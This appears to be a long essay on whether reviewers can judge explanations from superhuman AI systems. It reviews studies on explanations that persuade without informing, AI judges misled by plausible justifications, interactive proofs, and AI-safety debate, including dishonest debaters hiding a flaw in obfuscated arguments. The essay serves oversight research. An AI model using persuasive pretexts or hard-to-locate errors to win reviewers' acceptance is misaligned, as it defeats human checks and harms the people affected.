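Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together in 2009. Instead, they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

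In one example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. After confirming the cues with nurses at another hospital, researchers built a training course based on the cues.

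By contrast, Kahneman and Klein would not trust a trader's feeling about a single stock, because the price should already reflect any public information that could predict it. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. He was presumably very sure of himself, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

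A reviewer can assess whether these conditions hold without understanding the reasoning behind any particular judgement. They hold for chess but look doubtful for reservoirs, because few reservoirs exist and their faults may take decades to appear. A developer could have the delegate practise on millions of simulated valleys, but it would then learn the simulation's regularities, including its mistakes.

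The conditions don't apply to machines exactly as they do to people. Kahneman and Klein accept that statistical formulas often beat experts where the cues are weak, largely because formulas use those cues consistently. A delegate might therefore be right about rock even where no human could learn to judge it intuitively. But even a formula needs similar past cases and a reliable measure of their outcomes.

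### Describing a robber

Asking for reasons can also damage the judgement itself. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery, asked half of them to describe the robber, and then had everyone try to pick him out of eight photographs. Those who had described him did worse. Psychologists call this *verbal overshadowing*. They have also studied it with voices and tastes, according to *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*.

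In the original experiment, people who described the robber were 25% worse at identifying him than people who had listed American states and capitals. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found that describing the robber straight after the video made people 4% less likely to pick him, while describing him 20 minutes later made them 16% less likely. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* cites research in which describing a face instead helped people recognise it.

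These experiments tested ordinary people's memory of a stranger, so they are only indirect evidence about experts. If the effect extends to a nurse's impression of a sick baby, the hospital should let her raise the alarm first and write down her reasons later. But that order is worse for honesty, because she could then invent a plausible cause for what she has already done, as Nisbett and Wilson's passers-by did with the stockings.

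Language models may not have this problem, because they often can't solve hard tasks without writing out their reasoning. When a model can reach a good answer without doing so, asking for reasons may still change the answer. An operator could test this by running the same cases with and without the request.

### Three obstacles and their remedies

A superhuman delegate's knowledge might have no verbal form. Its network could sort rock surveys the way a sexer sorts chicks, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a sentence. The delegate could help by demonstrating its judgment, ranking hundreds of real and invented sites for the villagers' hydrologist to study until she could predict the next ranking. She would learn which sites the delegate treats as alike, but not whether it is right to do so.

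Some knowledge can be put into words, but would take too long to read. Suppose the delegate's forecast consists of ten million small calculations, each simple enough for a student to check in a minute. Checking them all would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. The remedy is to summarize the few steps that mattered most and leave out the rest. But someone has to choose what to leave out, and if the delegate does, the villagers must again ask whether it omitted what decided the case.

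Even a one-page explanation is useless to readers who don't know the concepts it uses. An engineer in 1700 could have read a page about electrical resistance but couldn't have judged whether it was correct. Such readers need to be taught the concepts first. A hydrologist might need years to learn a new theory of fractured rock, far longer than Uber had to lodge its appeal.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

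Chess programs present all three obstacles, and they have been better than every human player for decades. AlphaZero, built by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. It searches through possible moves and replies, using a neural network to evaluate positions. The exact explanation of any move is that the search gave it the best estimated value, but this teaches a player nothing.

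*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to extract from AlphaZero knowledge that people don't have. The full account appeared in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had searched but not chosen.

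AlphaZero's network turns every position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for a set of weights that, applied to those numbers, would score the preferred line at least as high as the rejected lines at each step. They used as few weights as they could. For plans that work by avoiding something, they required the preferred line to score no higher than the rejected lines. Each set of weights was a candidate concept, which might track how freely White's pieces can move, for example, or something no player has named.

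To filter out useless candidates, the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked for novelty by keeping only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce more closely than patterns from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

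Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied them alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
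| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before their lessons and 24 of 51 (47%) after them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out better. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

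Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it supports little more than that. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The grandmasters solved different puzzles before and after the teaching, so some of the change could reflect the puzzles' difficulty. They may also have just learned to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they ruled out general improvement by training another copy on random positions, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters.

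The grandmasters seem to have acquired some of AlphaZero's tacit knowledge without anyone putting it into words. The researchers describe the concepts only vaguely and warn that any label would oversimplify them. If the villagers' hydrologist learned from the delegate in the same way, she too might be unable to explain her judgement fully. The villagers could still question her under oath, and she could tell them which other valleys the delegate's reasons should apply to, so they would notice if the delegate treated the next valley differently.

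But her training would have a serious weakness. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable because AlphaZero wins. A hydrologist who learned to match the delegate's answers would also learn its errors, and she would have no wins or losses to reveal them.

### Lessons by conversation

More recent work has proposed better teaching methods and examined whether the lessons last. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a language-model version of AlphaZero could question players to find out what they already understand, then set puzzles just beyond that level. It could also coin words for concepts that human language lacks. Nobody has yet tried this on grandmasters.

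*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) used a behavioural task to study whether people keep a machine's strategy and pass it on. It argues that this requires people to be able to recognise that the strategy is better, learn it and teach it to others. Superhuman accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that people can learn from a machine. Biologists had not yet gained new intuitions from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures at superhuman levels, whereas board-game players had absorbed ideas from AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo.

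*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes judging an AI's explanation by whether scientists can then solve problems or predict observations that they couldn't before. The test is demanding because feeling enlightened isn't enough to pass it. It also requires problems with known answers, and the villagers have no known answers about the state of the rock eighty years from now.

### Whether to insist on reasons

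A strict duty to give reasons would have required the neonatal nurses to wait for the blood test. It would also encourage people to invent reasons, as a chick sexer would if a form required them. But exempting everyone who claims tacit knowledge would excuse the typhoid doctor as well as the nurses.

People who favour strictness can point out that much knowledge that supposedly couldn't be put into words was put into words once someone studied it. Researchers identified the cues the nurses used, and written instructions helped novices sort chicks. A delegate's developer would have little incentive to pay for similar research if the law accepted "it just knows" as a reason. But such research takes time, and babies would have died if the nurses' hospital had waited for it. It may also capture only part of the skill, as the vague descriptions of AlphaZero's concepts suggest.

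Those who would relax the duty can answer that a decision-maker could admit it can't explain a judgement and offer other evidence, such as its past results or similar cases it has decided. That would at least be honest, and if it cited similar cases, the villagers could argue that their valley was different. But evidence that a decision-maker is usually right doesn't help someone find out whether it was wrong this time.

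The duty to give reasons should be stricter when a mistake would be more serious. A nurse's unexplained alarm leads to a test that soon confirms or refutes it, so a hospital risks little by acting on it. The law could treat the reservoir delegate similarly, letting it order test drilling on an unexplained judgement but requiring reasons before anyone floods the valley. This rule would sometimes leave the public with a worse reservoir, because drilling can't show how water will move through the rock over eighty years.

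## When explanations persuade without informing

Requiring a delegate to give reasons before flooding a valley protects the villagers there only if the reasons help someone spot a bad choice. Reasons can also make readers more willing to accept the choice, whether it is good or bad. Experimenters can separate these effects by showing people an AI system's right and wrong answers and comparing how many of each they accept with and without an explanation.

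### Two rates and the gap between them

Suppose a reader judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With no explanation, she accepts 60 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. Her *hit rate*, the share of right answers she accepts, is 60%. Her *false-acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 40%. The gap of 20 points measures how well she can tell right answers from wrong ones. If she accepted everything, or tossed a coin each time, the gap would be about zero.

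An explanation *informs* her if it widens the gap, for example by leading her to accept 75% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It *merely persuades* her if it raises both rates by about the same amount, say to 80% and 60%. An explanation can also do some of each. If it moved her to 85% and 50%, she would accept more wrong answers than before, but the gap would have grown to 35 points.

Her overall accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, so 180 of the 200 answers are right and 20 are wrong. When she accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, she accepts 108 right answers and rejects 12 wrong ones, for 120 correct judgements (60%). After the explanation that merely persuades her, she accepts 144 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones, for 152 correct judgements (76%). Her accuracy rises by 16 points because she accepts more answers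 from a system that is usually right. But she is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and she now accepts 12 wrong answers instead of 8. Since a superhuman delegate would presumably be right most of the time, its explanations could improve reviewers' average accuracy in this way while making them worse at catching its errors.

None of this measures whether an explanation is honest. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) likewise treats an explanation's faithfulness as separate from its usefulness to readers. A pretext could inform readers if it happened to contain good evidence about whether the answer was right, and an honest explanation could persuade them without informing them.

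### Eight exam problems

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. They chose the answers so that each person saw four right and four wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

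Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace (its chain of thought), and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth read a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, which a second model wrote afterwards. The last read a two-sided explanation, in which the second model gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

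Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and recall, or hit rate. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of wrong answers that people rejected. The false-acceptance rate is therefore 100 plus the hit rate minus twice the accuracy. For the two-sided explanations, that is 100 + 67.7 − 120.8, or 46.9%.

| What readers saw | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | Gap |
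|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The researchers also give the two rates directly, with slightly different figures. Readers accepted 54.0% of wrong answers when they saw a trace and 54.2% when they saw no explanation.

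Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for traces don't support that conclusion. Traces raised the hit rate by about 15 points and left the false-acceptance rate roughly unchanged, so the gap between the two rates grew as much as with two-sided explanations. Even one-sided explanations, which came closest to mere persuasion, widened the gap somewhat.

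The researchers also say that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. It was 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided ones.

Preferring two-sided explanations is still defensible. About half of their gain over the answer alone came from readers accepting fewer wrong answers, while all of the traces' gain came from readers accepting more right ones. Someone who fears flooding the wrong valley more than rejecting a good site would choose the two-sided version, even though the gap is the same.

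The significance tests don't settle much of this, because they compare each group only with the two-sided group. People who saw just the answer had 28% lower odds of judging correctly than those who read both sides (p = 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). One-sided explanations raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer by 73% compared with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). Traces did not differ significantly from two-sided explanations in accuracy (p = 0.933), acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.139) or acceptance of right ones (p = 0.072).

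Nobody tested the difference in accuracy between readers given traces and readers given no explanation. A rough calculation from the published totals suggests that readers given traces were about 7 points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. So the experiment doesn't establish whether traces inform readers.

Readers were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said this of traces in only 56.5% of cases. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more accurately when they found it unhelpful (66.7% correct, against 55.8%). The unhelpful traces may have been muddled ones that led to wrong answers. If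 so, the muddle was a useful warning, which readers would lose if a delegate always wrote clearly.

### Deliberate persuasion

An earlier kind of explanation listed the features that had most influenced a prediction, but it usually failed to improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested whether fluent prose would do better. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the person's details and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters also read an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

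Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, whatever their style, although the researchers had expected more persuasive ones to make people less accurate. People followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, but the increase was clearly significant only for the neutral version. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and seem to have put some readers off.

Following a system that is right 70% of the time should normally improve accuracy. When Marusich and colleagues looked into why it hadn't, they found that much of the extra agreement came on cases where the AI was wrong. This is consistent with people being persuaded without being informed, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and present it as exploratory.

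AI systems asked to judge explanations in people's place can be persuaded too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read both text and images. Each model saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers then added an explanation supporting the answer and left everything else unchanged.

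With no explanation, the judges accepted an average of 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones. With a plain justification, they accepted 87.4% of right answers and 70.3% of wrong ones. Both rates rose by more than ten points, while the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 19.1 points to 17.1. Cai and colleagues also measured how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones in a way that allows for percentages bunching together near 100%, and found no clear change on average. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone would not have shown how much more often the judges accepted both right and wrong answers.

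Here too, the researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, and on average they did no better than a plain justification. The explanation did have to be about the case, because vague text that only looked like an explanation made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. Two of the 14 judges resisted persuasion. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded little to the content of the explanations, and GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although it was susceptible on a second set of pictures.

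Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. When asked a set of easy questions directly, they answered 93.2% correctly. They rejected 84% of wrong answers presented without an explanation, but only 77% of those presented with a persuasive one. Telling the judges to answer the question themselves first, or to be conservative, helped on average but not for every model.

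### Putting the evidence beside the explanation

An explanation may be safer if readers can look at the evidence behind it. In a question-answering experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. But they opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have been reassured more by the names of good sources than by their contents.

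In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues made the evidence harder to ignore. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Participants could click a button to open two documents on the same screen, with the names of the sources removed. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the system was or wasn't certain.

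Participants overwhelmingly said the documents were the most useful thing they had, whether the system was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. People who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the evidence. Because everyone could open the documents, the experiment can't show whether access to them reduced acceptance of wrong verdicts.

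An early trial run by Warren and colleagues may be more revealing. They asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. Several read the documents closely and largely ignored the AI and its explanation, so the researchers changed the question and set a five-minute limit. Those readers had little need for an explanation because they had the time and evidence to check the claims themselves, but the villagers' hydrologist would still need one for the eighty-year forecast.

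### Fewer appeals

An explanation can also affect whether a person who loses a case decides to contest the result. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read neither. The results come from a UCD Smurfit School press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, so some caution is warranted.

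On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling treated with respect was the strongest link between explanations and trust.

When explanations reduce appeals, whether this is good for contestability depends on who stops appealing. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal if they heard no reasons. That makes 500 appeals, 50 of them from people who were wronged. Now suppose explanations cut the total to 400. If they merely persuade, appeals fall by a fifth in both groups, and 40 of the wronged people appeal, ten fewer than before. If they inform, the 400 might consist of 340 people who lost rightly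 and 60 who were wronged, ten more than before. The court would see the same drop in its caseload either way.

The Dublin experiment can't distinguish these cases because, according to the press release, the groups differed in the explanation they read, not in whether the ruling was sound. The explanation of how the AI worked is the more worrying of the two. It apparently described the system in general, which would do little to help people find a mistake in their own case, yet it reduced their intention to appeal almost as much as the other did.

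The result can still reasonably be called a benefit. A hopeless appeal costs the loser money and keeps other people waiting, and a court that explains itself treats people better than one that doesn't. Human courts have a similar effect on those who lose. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, but that the difference shrinks if the AI judge holds a hearing and gives decisions that are easier to interpret.

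But people may accept a wrong decision because it came with an explanation, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worried. The danger is greater when few others can find the mistake. If a human judge misreads a precedent, a lawyer may notice even if the client is satisfied. The villagers have no one to check the rock forecast for them in this way, so if an explanation satisfied them, probably no one else would challenge it.

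All of these people were responding to experiments, which recorded whether they intended to appeal rather than whether they did. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process in Britain had affected an individual whose case went through it.

### From volunteers to professional reviewers

Most of the human readers in these experiments were volunteers who spent a few minutes on each question for a few dollars. A judge, a benefits referee or a hydrologist has more knowledge, more time and a reputation to protect. She can look up citations, redo calculations and hear from people who object to the decision. This should help her catch false statements and faulty arguments, so she would probably accept them less easily than the volunteers did.

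How much an explanation helps also depends on what the reader already knows. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they knew the answer at once judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 63.6% with a trace. With a trace, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 58.9% among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, and from 47.4% to 61.7% among people who thought they might solve it given more time. The groups were small, particularly the confident one, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that traces mainly help people who don't already know the answer.

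A superhuman delegate would put professionals in the same position as the high-school graduates. The hydrologist knows far more about rock than the graduates knew about chemistry, but the delegate's forecast for the reservoir would be as far beyond her as the exam problems were beyond them. The exam experiment may therefore be a better guide to how well she would judge that forecast than a study of hydrologists doing ordinary work.

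The delegate might also argue better than anyone she had dealt with. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They measured persuasion, which is a different task from explaining a technical decision. Still, a reviewer who has learned to resist human advocates may not be able to resist such a system.

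An institution could measure how explanations affect its own staff. Nevada's employment department, for example, could give its referees a set of practice cases, plant known mistakes in half of the AI-written rulings, and attach the AI's explanation for only some of the referees. Comparing the two groups' hit rates and false-acceptance rates would show whether the explanations helped referees find mistakes or only made them more likely to sign the rulings. A similar exercise for hydrologists could use only mistakes that a human knew how to plant, and the delegate's own mistakes might be much harder to see.

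## Checking an explanation piece by piece

The villagers' hydrologist can't judge the delegate's 400 pages as a whole, but she could choose individual steps to check carefully and ignore how convincing the rest sounds. Whether this would protect the village depends on where the mistakes are and how reliably she can check a step.

### Two balls and a coin

Computer scientists call this kind of arrangement an *interactive proof*. A powerful *prover* makes a claim, and a much weaker *verifier* asks questions, usually chosen at random, before deciding whether to accept the claim.

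Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether sheswapped them. He can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and he has one chance in 1,024 of guessing right ten times in a row. After ten right answers, she has strong evidence that the colours differ.

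Her method has the two properties a checking procedure needs. *Soundness* means the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, and *completeness* means she usually accepts a true one. They resemble the false-acceptance and hit rates in the experiments on explanations, but those rates were averages over a set of questions, whereas soundness has to hold for every false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses.

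*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) builds on a 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE. The theorem implies that a fast verifier can in principle use an interactive proof to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. But somebody first has to state the problem as a precise computation, and few official decisions come in that form.

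### Fifty bad steps or one

Suppose an explanation has 1,000 steps, and the hydrologist can tell whether any one of them is correct. She checks steps at random and may draw the same one twice. If 50 steps are wrong, each draw has a 95% chance of missing them, so the chance that 59 draws all miss is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%.

The number of random checks needed to find an error depends on the share of steps that are wrong, not on the length of the explanation. One person checking a calculation a minute would need about 80 years of full-time work to check all ten million in the delegate's forecast. If 5% of them were wrong, she could check 59 at random in about an hour and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

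| Bad steps in 1,000 | Chance that one check finds one | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 1% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

But a single bad step may be enough to make an explanation false. Even if the hydrologist never drew the same step twice, she would have to check 950 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of finding the bad one, so random checking would save her almost no work. If she stopped after 59 checks, she would have only about a 6% chance of finding it.

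She will make mistakes too. If she has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a good step, an explanation with no errors will pass all 59 checks only about 55% of the time. She could recheck any step that fails and reject the explanation only if the step fails twice. If her two attempts were independent, an error-free explanation would then pass more than 99% of the time, but a step that confused her once may well confuse her again.

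### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Classical theory treats the verifier as a computer program that never makes mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) replace the program with a fallible person who questions a language model.

The claim and the records behind it stay fixed. In each round, the person chooses a question, the model supplies the details, and the person does a check she decided on in advance. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if she runs out of rounds. She can ask for clarification, but the answers don't count as evidence.

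The evidence for a claim starts at 1. If a check would pass a false claim at most 95% of the time, passing it multiplies the evidence by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person checking accepts the claim only once the evidence reaches 20, which takes 59 passes. If she carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, each pass counts for less, and she needs 66.

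The first theorem, on soundness, guarantees that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5%, however the model adapts its answers. When the claim is false, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler playing a game that is at best fair. If the gambler starts with £1, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%.

The second theorem, on completeness, gives a lower bound on the chance of accepting a true claim. The bound is the chance that an honest model answers adequately times the chance that the person checks correctly, multiplied across all rounds. An extra check therefore helps catch false claims, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. For a reviewer who is 90% reliable in each of 66 rounds, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only about 0.1%, which is too low to be useful.

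Applying the theorems requires three numbers: how often a check can pass a false claim, how often an honest model gives an adequate answer, and how often the person carries out the check correctly. The last is particularly hard to justify because it has to hold even if the model gives accurate answers in a form that makes the check confusing. An average from a trial with cooperative models would not be enough.

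Zhang and colleagues show how demanding this is with a conference timetable that has to meet 100 requirements, such as never booking a speaker into two sessions at once. If a faulty timetable might break only one requirement, a reviewer who is 90% reliable needs 332 random checks to reach the threshold. A reviewer who made no mistakes could know whether the timetable was sound after checking each requirement once.

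The researchers ran simulations, with no human participants, in which one language model defended an answer and a weaker one questioned it. The simulations left out the fixed checks that the theorems require. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, perhaps because it no longer knew enough to ask useful questions. When GPT-5.5 answered the same questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them, Gemini accepted 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

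The theorems cover only whether a claim is true. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave aside how the model arrived at it, so a pretext consisting of true statements would pass every check.

### Making errors easy to hit

Random checks work much better when a single error affects many of the possible checks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Rusins Freivalds's 1977 test for checking the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers.

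Multiplying two grids of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the usual way takes a billion multiplications and produces a grid of a million numbers. If one of those numbers is wrong, a verifier who recalculates a single number at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error.

Freivalds' test checks whether A times B equals C. The verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, t. She multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by t. If A times B equals C, the two results must match, so if they differ, C is wrong. The test takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

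For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the prover claims that the last number is 51. If t is (0, 1), B times t is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). The prover's grid times t is (22, 51), so the verifier catches the error. Of the four possible lists of 0s and 1s, the two ending in 1 expose it.

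For a grid of any size, each test catches a false product at least half the time, even if only one number is wrong. If five tests each use a new random list, the chance that all of them miss the error is at most 1 in 32.

Most written explanations have no such structure. If the delegate misreads one rock survey, only the steps that use that survey will be wrong. A reviewer can sometimes design a check in which errors spread, but she needs a different one for each kind of claim.

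### Letting an opponent choose the step

If only one step in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer could save a lot of work by asking someone who knows which one it is. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to point it out. In debate, two equally capable systems defend opposite answers before a less capable judge, and each tries to expose the flaws in the other's case.

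A recursive version of debate could let a judge check only one step of a long argument. The first debater divides its 1,000-step argument into ten parts. The opponent chooses a part to dispute, and the first debater divides that part into ten. After the opponent has chosen three times, a single step is left for the judge to check. This relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater wins by finding a flaw, whereas a single model writing a two-sided explanation gets no reward for finding one.

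The original theory assumed ideal debaters, and the only experiment used images of handwritten digits. *AI safety via debate* called for significant research on whether the method works with human judges. The theory also let the honest debater use computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which no real system could manage. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest debater needs far less computation and can still win even if its opponent uses exponentially more. Their proofs take the human's judgements as correct by definition, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so they don't cover a judge who makes mistakes.

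### A flaw neither side can find

An opponent must find the bad step before it can point to it. In an *obfuscated argument*, one step is wrong, but neither debater can work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates this with an example about prime numbers from Beth Barnes's 2020 work.

Computers can quickly tell that a very large number is not prime, meaning that it is the product of smaller numbers, without finding those smaller numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, and splits this into thousands of smaller claims, each that no number in a certain range divides the original number. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, it would have to find a number that divides the original, and for some very large numbers nobody knows how to do that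 in a reasonable time. If it picks a range at random, it will probably pick a true claim and lose, even though it was right about the main question.

This would be a serious problem for the villagers. A rival AI system might be confident that the reservoir forecast was wrong but unable to show the judge where. The judge would then see a detailed argument in which the other side couldn't point to any error.

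In *prover-estimator debate*, the first debater, the prover, again divides its argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, no longer has to find the bad step and instead gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of those probabilities, and the debate continues on that claim. If one of 1,000 claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give every claim a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't exploit the hidden error, because it can't identify which estimate is badly wrong.

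The proof that honesty wins assumes limits on the debaters' computing power. An estimator with resources comparable to the prover's can then give probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, so the prover gains no advantage even from an error it could locate. The proof also makes a more restrictive assumption, that the right answer has a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion would survive small errors in the probabilities. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right is not stable, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that they are all right from 100% to 37%, if the steps are independent. An argument with several separate lines of evidence is more likely to be stable.

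### Debates with people and machines as judges

Three experiments published in 2026 tested debate or an alternative to it on actual questions. They compared these methods with *consultancy*, in which an AI system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to judge claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose people so that about half started with a false general belief about the subject. Each person in the debate group picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in this group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

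The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028) but is easy to overrate. The percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. With so few judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than tossing a coin, and the debate group had started about ten points behind the consultancy group. When the researchers combined judges' answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having groups discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

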